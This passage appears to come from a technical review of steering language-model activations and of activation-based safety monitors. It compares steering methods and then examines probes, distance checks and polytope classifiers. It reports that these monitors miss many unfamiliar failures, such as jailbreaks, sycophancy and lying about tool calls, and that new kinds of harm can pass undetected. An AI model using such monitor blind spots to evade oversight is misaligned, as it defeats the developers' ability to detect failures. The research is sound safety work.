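Steering with a probe's vector instead of the difference of means weakens the effect further. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared 14 directions, ranging from the difference of means to a probe's vector, at strengths that caused equal side effects. The probe's vector had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and at equal side effects it could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. If behaviour responds only to the part of the push along the difference of means, the probe's vector should have at most about 0.7 times the effect (0.46 × 1.5). This rule reproduced the shape of the measured curve in all six cases, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, although it underestimated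 the effect in two places.

### Steering towards a whole concept

Most categories have far more than four members, and a researcher may have examples of only some of them. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods for finding the region of activation space that belongs to a whole concept. It covers four unordered concepts (animals, countries, vehicles and plants) and two ordered ones (days and years). For each member, such as "lion", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in that word, and the researchers recorded the activation just before the word. They repeated the analysis on ten subsets of the data, leaving out either scattered members or a whole group, such as the birds.

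Two of the methods give a single direction through the origin. One takes the difference of means between texts with and without the concept, and the other trains a direction to detect the concept and steer towards it. Five methods give an affine subspace, whose points have the form

p = b + Lz.

The offset b is the mean activation for the concept, the columns of L are up to 16 directions, and z gives the position within the subspace. Five of the methods find these directions using differences between pairs of class means, a multinomial probe, a probe that favours few dimensions, principal components, or factor analysis, which is similar to principal components but models noise separately in each coordinate. The other three use sparse autoencoder latents, the bell-shaped regions of Shafran and colleagues, and a curve through the class means.

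To test a shape, the researchers draw random points from it and move the activation part of the way to each point:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αp.

The model answers an everyday instruction while the edit fades over the course of the response. With 30 points for each of five instructions, every test produces 150 answers. A judge model scores them from 0 to 2 on whether they express the concept, read fluently and follow the instruction. A fourth score, for diversity, uses entropy to measure how evenly the answers cover the concept's members and groups. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all four, so one low score pulls it down sharply. The averages over all six concepts, except where a method needs an order, were:

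| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five affine methods | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
| Bell-shaped regions | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means, one direction | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Trained direction | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
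| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The affine methods scored higher than the single directions in every model, but in Llama the gap was only about 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 across concepts and subsets. In Gemma-3-1B, they scored higher mainly because the model's output expressed the concept more often. The method based on pairs of class means scored 1.64 for the concept, against 0.63 for the single difference of means. Their diversity scores were much closer, at 1.53 and 1.42.

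In the three larger models, the most effective method was to instruct the model to make the concept the subject of its answer, but Gemma-3-1B often failed to follow this instruction. In *CLaS-Bench*, by contrast, a difference of means beat instructions at setting Llama's output language.

### How much the offset matters

Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of the affine methods' advantage to the offset. Without it, the sampled points scattered around the origin, and scores fell in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, even random points around the concept's mean, chosen without any recovered directions, scored 1.39. Their diversity score was 1.53, matching the best affine method.

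The sampling procedure may exaggerate the importance of the offset. As the paper describes it, the coefficient for a single direction comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half the samples point away from the concept. Subspaces without an offset have the same symmetry, since each point is as likely as its mirror image. Ordinary steering always pushes towards the concept. The researchers also tried adding the single directions in this usual way, but the answers then kept returning to a few members of the concept.

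The offset also contains whatever all activations have in common. Without the offset, the edit scales this common part by 1 − α, which could damage the text regardless of the concept. Using the mean activation on ordinary text as the offset would show how much of the benefit is specific to the concept.

The random points did much worse in the other three models. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that the mean alone may not be enough in those models, but the text from Llama and Qwen also had low fluency scores, 0.64 and 0.27 out of 2. Random noise in thousands of dimensions could have caused the low scores. Steering to the mean without noise would be a cleaner test of whether the mean is enough.

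The scores also changed little between a one-dimensional subspace and a 16-dimensional one. The animals came from six classes, whose means would span five dimensions if they formed a simplex. If position in the subspace determined which animal the model mentioned, more dimensions should have improved coverage. Much of the variety may instead come from the different instructions and from random disturbance of any kind.

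The recovered regions extend beyond the examples. Steering Gemma-3-1B with factor analysis produced 72 instances of animals that were not in the training data. However, in Gemma-3-27B, and with some methods in Qwen, some real concepts scored lower than a control list of unrelated nouns, such as "king", "rain" and "door", so a flat subspace may describe those concepts poorly.

MAxBench tests whether a region yields many different animals. It is harder to choose a point that yields a bird instead of a mammal. Shafran and colleagues give examples of that kind of control, in which moving to the centre of one of their regions set a broad topic and a step along a local direction then often selected a narrower topic within it.

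Appapogu and colleagues tested curves in the main comparison only on days:

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Five affine methods | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Difference of means, one direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

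The affine methods also had some days missing, so the fairer comparison is with the second row, where the curve has no clear advantage. However, the main thing a curve adds is the order of the days, and none of the scores depends on that order.

The researchers did not try a curved method on animals or any other unordered concept, because fitting the curve requires an order in which to connect the means. Their benchmark therefore gives no evidence on whether a curved surface would suit those concepts better than a flat one.

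### Following a curve through the means

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests the order directly. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 principal components and took the mean for each correct answer. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every mean, and closed it into a loop for days and months.

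They fitted a second curve to the average output probabilities for each answer. Distances along the two curves were closely correlated (0.89 to 0.999 across the four tasks). Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve (0.36 to 0.89).

The researchers then moved the activation from one mean to another in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of that line, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

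To measure how natural an output distribution p was, they found the nearest distribution q on the output curve and calculated

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero if the two are identical. Added up over the 50 steps, the distances were:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve is nearly three times better than the straight path, but the weekday totals are small. An even mixture of Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from certainty about either day, so a total of 0.93 is equivalent to fewer than three such mixtures in 50 steps. The straight path seems to stay near one day for most of its length, then switch quickly to another.

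For an unordered category, a direct switch is desirable, since moving from English to French shouldn't pass through German. A flat simplex also predicts a direct switch. The measure of naturalness counts a mixture of Monday and Thursday as an error because the output curve contains mainly mixtures of neighbouring days. It therefore assumes that intermediate outputs should follow the order of the week.

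The two edits also differ in how much of the activation they change. The curved edit changes only the 64 principal components, while the straight one replaces the entire activation with an average. A useful control would follow straight segments from Monday's mean to Tuesday's and so on, to test whether the curvature matters or whether passing through each day's mean in order is enough.

A reverse test gives somewhat better evidence for the curve. The researchers chose a sequence of outputs that passes through the days in order, then searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The search moved towards the curve. For weekdays, the path it found matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. The search didn't use the activation curve, so the method didn't guarantee this match. However,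 a path that makes Tuesday the most likely answer at some point probably has to pass near Tuesday's mean, whatever the shape between the means.

Manifold steering is more clearly useful when intermediate values mean something. In a small video model of a car climbing a hill, steering along a straight path between two positions produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the slope. The method also worked with two variables. After Llama had learned a five-by-five grid of words from a long random walk, steering along one axis of a fitted surface barely changed the position on the other.

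In Llama 3.1 70B, the representations of questions that added larger numbers of days formed separate circles, and the model's answers to these questions were more uncertain. Moving around one of these circles kept the days in order and preserved much of the uncertainty. A single curve through seven mean representations, one for each day, would miss this second dimension, uncertainty.

The researcher has to supply both the labelled means and the order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning distances in activation space and following the shortest path under those distances. The method reliably reached the target answer in all four tasks of an arithmetic benchmark, and its paths were more natural than those of other methods when there were few possible answers. It could in principle work for languages or animals, but the benchmark is a poor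 test of that because its answers have a known order.

### Adding a probe in the right space

Even a switch between two values can disturb unrelated tokens. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues argue that adding a probe's vector to an activation confuses two types of vector. A probe's vector β and a token's vector γ each give a score when multiplied by a context vector λ, but neither is itself a context vector.

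Doubling the first coordinate of every context vector and halving it in every token vector and probe leaves all the scores unchanged. But adding the probe β now moves the context only a quarter as far along that coordinate, relative to the new scale, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

Dual steering avoids this by describing a context through its average token vector, weighted by the next-token probabilities:

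φ(λ) = Σᵧ P(y | λ)γᵧ.

This average is of the same type as β. The method looks for a context vector λₜ such that

φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

Suppose that after "He is my", a model gives "father" 79%, "mother" 1% and "friend" 20%. Let their vectors be (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let β be the vector for "mother" minus the one for "father". When "mother" and "father" become equally likely, the probabilities are:

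| Method | Father | Mother | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 79% | 1% | 20% |
| Adding β to λ | 23.5% | 23.5% | 53% |
| Dual steering | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Plain addition moves the context along a straight line, so midway it raises the probability of "friend", the word outside the contrast, as in the earlier example of "Paris" and "Berlin". Dual steering moves probability directly from "father" to "mother". If the push continues until "father" and "mother" have exchanged probabilities, plain addition also returns "friend" to 20%. In this example, then, the leak affects partial edits but not a complete switch.

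Park and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches a given probe score with the smallest change to the output. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities to the new ones. If A(λ) is the logarithm of Σᵧ exp(λ·γᵧ), this divergence equals

A(λ) − φ(λ₀)·λ + constant.

The gradient of A is φ(λ), so the gradient of the divergence is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). Where the divergence is smallest among all contexts with the same value of β·λ, this gradient must be a multiple of β, which gives the equation for dual steering.

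The second part of the theorem assumes that the probe's score fixes the target concept's probability. It also assumes that the concept divides probability in the same proportion within every pair of words, such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt", and has no effect on words outside the pairs. Under these assumptions, the divergence splits into one term for the concept and one for everything else. Since the probe's score fixes the concept's term, the smallest total change is also the smallest change to everything else.

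Not every dual step is possible, because φ must stay inside the convex hull of the token vectors. With one token per language, this rules out the one-versus-rest edit from the start of the section. If the model is certain of English, German and Russian have zero probability, so the edit can't subtract a third from each. Park and colleagues handle such boundaries by taking small steps with a correction that first spreads the probability over more tokens.

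Tests of dual steering on Gemma-3-4B used web text and more than 300 word pairs, covering English to French and three changes of verb form. In one example, the text ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while plain addition shifted much of it to words such as "to" partway through. Across the contrasts, dual steering generally preserved the probabilities and ranking of other words better than plain addition did. In an image model, when plain addition steered from a cat towards dogs, the top result midway was a picture of both animals, which is a separate option rather than a state halfway between "cat" and "dog".

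Simply adding the difference between average context vectors also worked well for several contrasts. This difference is the right type of vector to add because it is itself a change in context. The mismatch is therefore mainly an argument against adding probe vectors, and it may help explain why they also steer poorly in the middle layers. For a probe from linear discriminant analysis, multiplying the probe's vector by the within-class covariance of activations gives a vector in the same direction as the difference of means.

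The theorem and the experiments cover only binary contrasts at the final softmax layer, whereas most steering takes place earlier in the network. The assumption about the probe also did not hold exactly. At the same probe score, the target concept typically had a lower probability in contexts steered by the dual method than in natural contexts.

### Matching the edit to the category

For an unordered category such as language, the best default steering vector is the target's mean activation minus the source's, if the source is known. Sterz and colleagues use this difference when the prompt and the answer are in different languages, and add only the target's vector when both are in the same language. If the source varies between inputs, overwriting the activation's component along the class means makes more sense than adding a one-versus-rest vector. MAxBench's edit is a cruder version of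 this overwriting, since it moves the whole activation towards the concept.

The right steering strength can vary between inputs even if the direction is correct. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* therefore sets the strength separately for each input, so that the activation lands in a basin along the path to the target language.

For days, months and other ordered categories, the choice of steering method depends on whether the intermediate values matter. Adding the difference of means is enough to replace Monday with Thursday, but moving gradually through Tuesday and Wednesday requires a path through their means. A curve is most useful for continuous variables, such as the mean of a list of numbers, where Sarfati and colleagues found that steering along a straight path made the predictions too spread out.

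Personas are harder to classify because it is unclear whether they form a category. Xu and colleagues found that the straight and curved paths nearly coincide when the distance along their graph is close to the straight-line distance, so one can check the ratio of these two distances before fitting a curve.

Dual steering is suited to moving a model from one set of words to another when the other next-token probabilities must stay the same. For a broad topic such as animals, prompting is the better first choice if the model follows instructions reliably.

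The argument for overwriting a language component is mostly geometric. None of these studies compares overwriting with the one-versus-rest and target-minus-source edits on the same unordered category, starting from every possible source. That comparison would also test the prediction from the opening example that a one-versus-rest vector needs more strength and leaves more of the source behind.

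## Monitoring which category is active

A developer may want to monitor a model's activations without changing them, for instance to raise an alarm when the model stops being the Assistant. A monitor for a categorical variable has to determine which value is active, how certain that is, and whether the activation belongs to any of the values in its training data. Probe accuracies for languages and user attributes measure only the first of these, because every test text had one of the values in the training data.

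### Separate probes or one multinomial probe

With K one-versus-rest probes, each probe gives its own probability, so several can fire on the same activation, or none. *SIDE* (2025), a method for image classifiers, therefore tracks the share of inputs on which exactly one class is active. A multinomial probe turns its scores sₖ into

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The probe's probabilities for the known values always sum to one, so they show how likely each value is relative to the others but not whether any of them fits.

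*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two designs by training a one-versus-rest probe for each value of a three-valued variable and converting the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Such a monitor should also keep the separate scores, since only those show whether any probe detected its value.

### A value outside the list

Suppose that a model has three known personas, whose class means e₁, e₂ and e₃ are orthogonal and of length one. The multinomial probe's score for persona k is 10 times the activation's component along eₖ. Each separate probe subtracts 5 from that score, so it fires when the component is above 0.5. A new persona lies at 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₄, where e₄ is orthogonal to the other three vectors:

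| Activation | Multinomial probe (%) | Separate probes (%) | Distance to nearest mean | Distance to simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1: e₁ | 99.99, 0, 0 | 99, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Even mixture: ½e₁ + ½e₂ | 49.8, 49.8, 0.3 | 50, 50, 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Both at full strength: e₁ + e₂ | 50, 50, 0 | 99, 99, 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated persona: e₄ | 33, 33, 33 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| New persona: 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₄ | 99.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 95, 1, 1 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

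The new persona gets scores of 8, 0 and 0, so the multinomial probe classifies it as persona 1 with over 99.9% confidence. The separate probes do little better, classifying it as persona 1 with 95% confidence. They help with the unrelated persona, where none of them fires, but not with one that resembles a known persona. Neither design uses the fourth coordinate, so even 0.8e₁ + 60e₄ would produce the same results.

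The distance to the class mean does include that coordinate, and here it is √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63. Whether that is large depends on how far known activations lie from their own mean. If they vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 4,000 dimensions, they are typically also 0.63 from their mean, and activations from the new persona with the same noise would be about 0.89 from it. The threshold therefore has to be based on held-out activations of the known personas.

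The even mixture is further from its nearest mean than the new persona is, so a check on that distance can't flag the new persona without also flagging the mixture. The distance to the nearest point of the simplex is 0 for the mixture and 0.61 for the new persona, so it separates them. This works only if the known values form a flat simplex rather than a curved surface.

### Distance checks in practice

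*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to its usual variation. It flags an input as unfamiliar if

minₖ √((x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ))

exceeds a threshold, where the μₖ are the class means and Σ is a covariance matrix that the classes share. If changes of topic often move known activations by 0.6 along e₄, this distance treats such a shift as normal.

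*MahaVar* (2026) adds a measure of how much an input's distances to the class means differ, because known inputs tend to be much closer to one mean than to the rest. In a persona monitor, this could cause more false alarms on mixtures, since an even mixture of two personas is equally far from both of their means.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much such checks help. The researchers trained safety classifiers on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy and lying about failed tool calls. At a threshold that rarely flagged ordinary safe conversations, a classifier caught 39% of the unfamiliar failures on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of the text's improbability raised this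 to only 45%, though that was a larger gain than they got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters.

An unfamiliar value can also be harmless, in which case flagging it is a false alarm. Feng and colleagues included 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure these false alarms. They suggest adding unfamiliar but harmless examples to the training data, which for a categorical monitor would mean adding new values to its list.

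Distance can also determine how much to trust a probe. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a good probe scored 0.63 on familiar data, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, but 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task. The probability the model gave its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57. A rule that relies more on this probability as the Mahalanobis distance grows scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 on the most distant data. For long answers, the probability was no better than chance, so the rule had little to gain from relying on it.

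### Between two means

An activation halfway between the English and French means could come from a model that is uncertain which language comes next, one that is mixing the two, or one that is about to switch. A probe score at a single token can't tell these apart, but further measurements can:

| State | Several continuations of the same text | Activations at later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Each is in one language, but not always the same one | Move to one mean once the text settles the question |
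| Mixing | Each combines both languages | Stay between the means or keep alternating |
| Switching | Most end up in the same new language | Leave one mean and settle at the other |

Another test is to add a clue to the text, such as a clearly French word. If the model was uncertain about the language, the word should move its activation most of the way to the French mean, while a model imitating a bilingual speaker may keep mixing languages.

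Sampling a model several times can distinguish errors that look the same in a single answer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested three models on 4,000 factual questions, taking the most likely answer and five random samples for each question. Among questions where none of the six answers was correct, an error counted as uncertain if at most two samples repeated it and confident if at least four did. Steering towards "unknown" raised the rate at which the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones. Steering along a random direction with the same side effect raised the rate by 1 to 9 points on uncertain errors. The probe separated the two kinds of error no better than the entropy of the first answer token did, so a monitor may not need activations to tell them apart.

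The states can also overlap, as in the number lists of Sarfati and colleagues, where the model became less certain while switching. A monitor should therefore follow the activations for a while before it reports a mixture.

Averaging activations over tokens removes information about when the category changes. If a reply starts in English and ends in French, its average activation may lie halfway between the English and French means even though no single token's does. Yet Stacey and colleagues found that averaging over the answer made probes more robust than using the last token. Probes scored 0.27 with the average and 0.20 with the last token on unfamiliar data, but almost the same on familiar data (0.58 and 0.57). A monitor could use the average to identify the main category and the separate tokens to detect changes.

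### The best probe is not the best steering vector

A probe's vector often steers poorly, but that doesn't matter for a monitor, which only reads activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also tested its 14 steering directions as probes. They belong to the family

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where Σ is the covariance within the classes and I the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means. A small λ gives more weight to directions in which members of the same class vary little.

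The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes had a λ close to the average variance within the classes and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. As a probe, the difference of means had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89, but steering worked best at or near that end of the family. In a sweep over ten layers per model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing direction in 59 of 60 cases.

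For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, and an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% larger effect than the difference of means. This gain shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same kind of text, so the truthfulness result is probably the better guide.

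Monitoring and steering also differed when the researchers transferred directions between models. Probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance, while differences of means kept 44 to 93% of their steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. All of these results are for two-valued concepts. Even so, failing to steer with a monitor's own vector is poor evidence that the monitor reads the wrong variable.

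### Several flat boundaries

A monitor that only has to detect harm, without naming the kind, may still face a categorical variable. If four kinds of harm lie at the corners of a tetrahedron and harmless text at its centre, like the "no language" state in the earlier example, isolating the harmless text takes more than one flat boundary, for instance one to cut off each corner. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a monitor of this form. After a step that extracts features z from the activation, the text counts as safe only if

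φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K.

The safe region is a polytope, and an activation beyond any one of its faces is unsafe.

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate polytope for each of 14 categories of harm. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder, clustered the harmful examples, and started training with one plane per cluster. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, two planes were best for 12 categories, and accuracy was between 95% and 99%. The paper describes this as 12 of 14, but its table has no result for one category. With randomly placed planes in a smaller model, the best number of planes ranged from 5 to 25, and many of the extra planes duplicated others.

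This doesn't show that two planes are better than one, because the searches with random planes started at two, and the score used to choose the number of clusters is undefined for a single cluster. A comparison with an ordinary linear probe on the same features would have settled the question.

Uehara and colleagues also tried curved boundaries. A cone flags every activation within a certain angle of an axis, and at 90 degrees it becomes a flat boundary. In a test of all 14 categories together, with 36 constraints, cones were 95.6% accurate, cylinders 95.0% and flat planes 94.0%. Nine of the 36 cones had opened into flat boundaries. The researchers attribute the planes' lower score to differences in the length of their vectors, which the other two designs rescale, so the gap may have little to do with curvature.

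As an outside baseline, they compared a polytope for Qwen2-1.5B with NemoGuard, a separate safety model from Nvidia, on 482 prompts:

| Monitor | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts allowed | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 96.5% | – |
| Polytope | 84.1% | 89.3% | 0.18 ms |
| NemoGuard on the output | 83.0% | 95.5% | 59.5 ms |
| NemoGuard on the input | 82.4% | 89.4% | 59.4 ms |

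The polytope is very fast because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. But it blocked only 1.7 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model refused by itself, a difference of at most eight prompts. It also rejected 7.2 percentage points more of the helpful prompts.

The classification tests used data from the same source as the training data, and the researchers leave new categories of harm to future work. A new kind of harm would be classified as safe if it didn't cross any of the existing planes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that extra constraints help. It used probes to penalise harmful or dishonest text during training, and a single linear probe gave about the same balance of safety and ability as a nonlinear polytope with 16 constraints.

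### Linear and nonlinear monitors on unfamiliar data

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained monitors for harmful prompts that add products of activation entries to a linear probe's score. A monitor can stop after the linear part if the answer is clear, and calculate the products only for ambiguous prompts. On about 1,700 test prompts, many of them adversarial, the F1 scores of the full monitors were:

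| Monitor | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Products of pairs only | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Small neural network | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Products of up to five | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The most complex monitor gained at most 1.4 points over the linear probe. In Qwen, the linear probe narrowly beat the neural network. The monitor with products of up to five entries beat the linear probe in Qwen by 1.85 points on held-out training data, but by only 0.04 on the test set. All the monitors scored about 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on the held-out training data, and these drops were far larger than the differences between designs.

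Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, rewrote 500 medical exam questions in four styles and trained probes to detect wrong answers in four models. The average AUROC for textbook style was 0.775. It fell by 0.095 in the other styles, by 0.03 in new medical specialties, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on questions from two other exam collections. Rewriting questions from the hardest collection in the original format made no difference.

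Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC by only 0.037 on average. On clinical notes, the hardest style, the plain difference of means beat the trained linear probe by 0.070. By contrast, it did poorly on truthfulness and sentiment, where the probes were tested on data like their training data. Correcting for variation within classes can help on familiar text but hurt on text that varies differently.

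The simplest method is not necessarily the safest. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes with closed-form solutions, such as ridge regression, were less robust than nonlinear probes, while linear probes trained by gradient descent were about as robust as the nonlinear ones. Probes on middle-layer activations were much more robust than probes on last-layer activations, although the two differed little on familiar data.

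Changing a probe's inputs may help more than giving it a nonlinear boundary. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built axes from contrasts between harmful and harmless personas, and report that probes using these axes generalised better across behaviours and datasets. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes activations relative to a set of reference examples. This method raised the AUROC from 63.0 to 75.3 for a probe transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another, but gave no average gain for safety probes (77.9 against 78.3).

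### Checks before relying on a monitor

A basic check is to compare the monitor with a classifier that uses only the words, as in the dispute over user attributes. If the monitor outperforms this classifier but misses a value, one possible reason is that the class means are equal, which a nonlinear probe can test.

Developers then need to set the threshold on text similar to what the probes will monitor. Mishra and colleagues found that the best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. The probes' probabilities were off by 0.34 on average, which a standard correction reduced to 0.135. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes ranked prompts about as well on two successors of each model, even though the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But thresholds didn't carry over between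 datasets, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

False alarms matter most when the value of interest is rare. Suppose a harmful persona appears in one conversation in 1,000, and a monitor catches 45% of these cases with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 45 of the 100 real cases and raise 999 false alarms.

The test data should also include long and multi-turn conversations, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) identifies as difficult for activation probes. If a monitor fails on new data, the similarity measure in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) can help explain why. The measure compares the monitor's vector with the vector of a probe trained on the new data, weighting each direction by how much the new data vary along it. The resulting similarity closely tracks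 the monitor's AUROC on the new data. However, training the second probe requires labels, and a developer who has them can measure the monitor's accuracy directly.

To test the monitor on unseen values, a developer can leave out one known persona at a time, train the monitor on the rest, and count how often it flags the left-out persona as unfamiliar instead of assigning it to a known one. Some left-out personas should closely resemble one in the training set, since both probe designs misclassify such personas with high confidence. The test should also include harmless mixtures of known personas, to measure how many false alarms the distance check adds.
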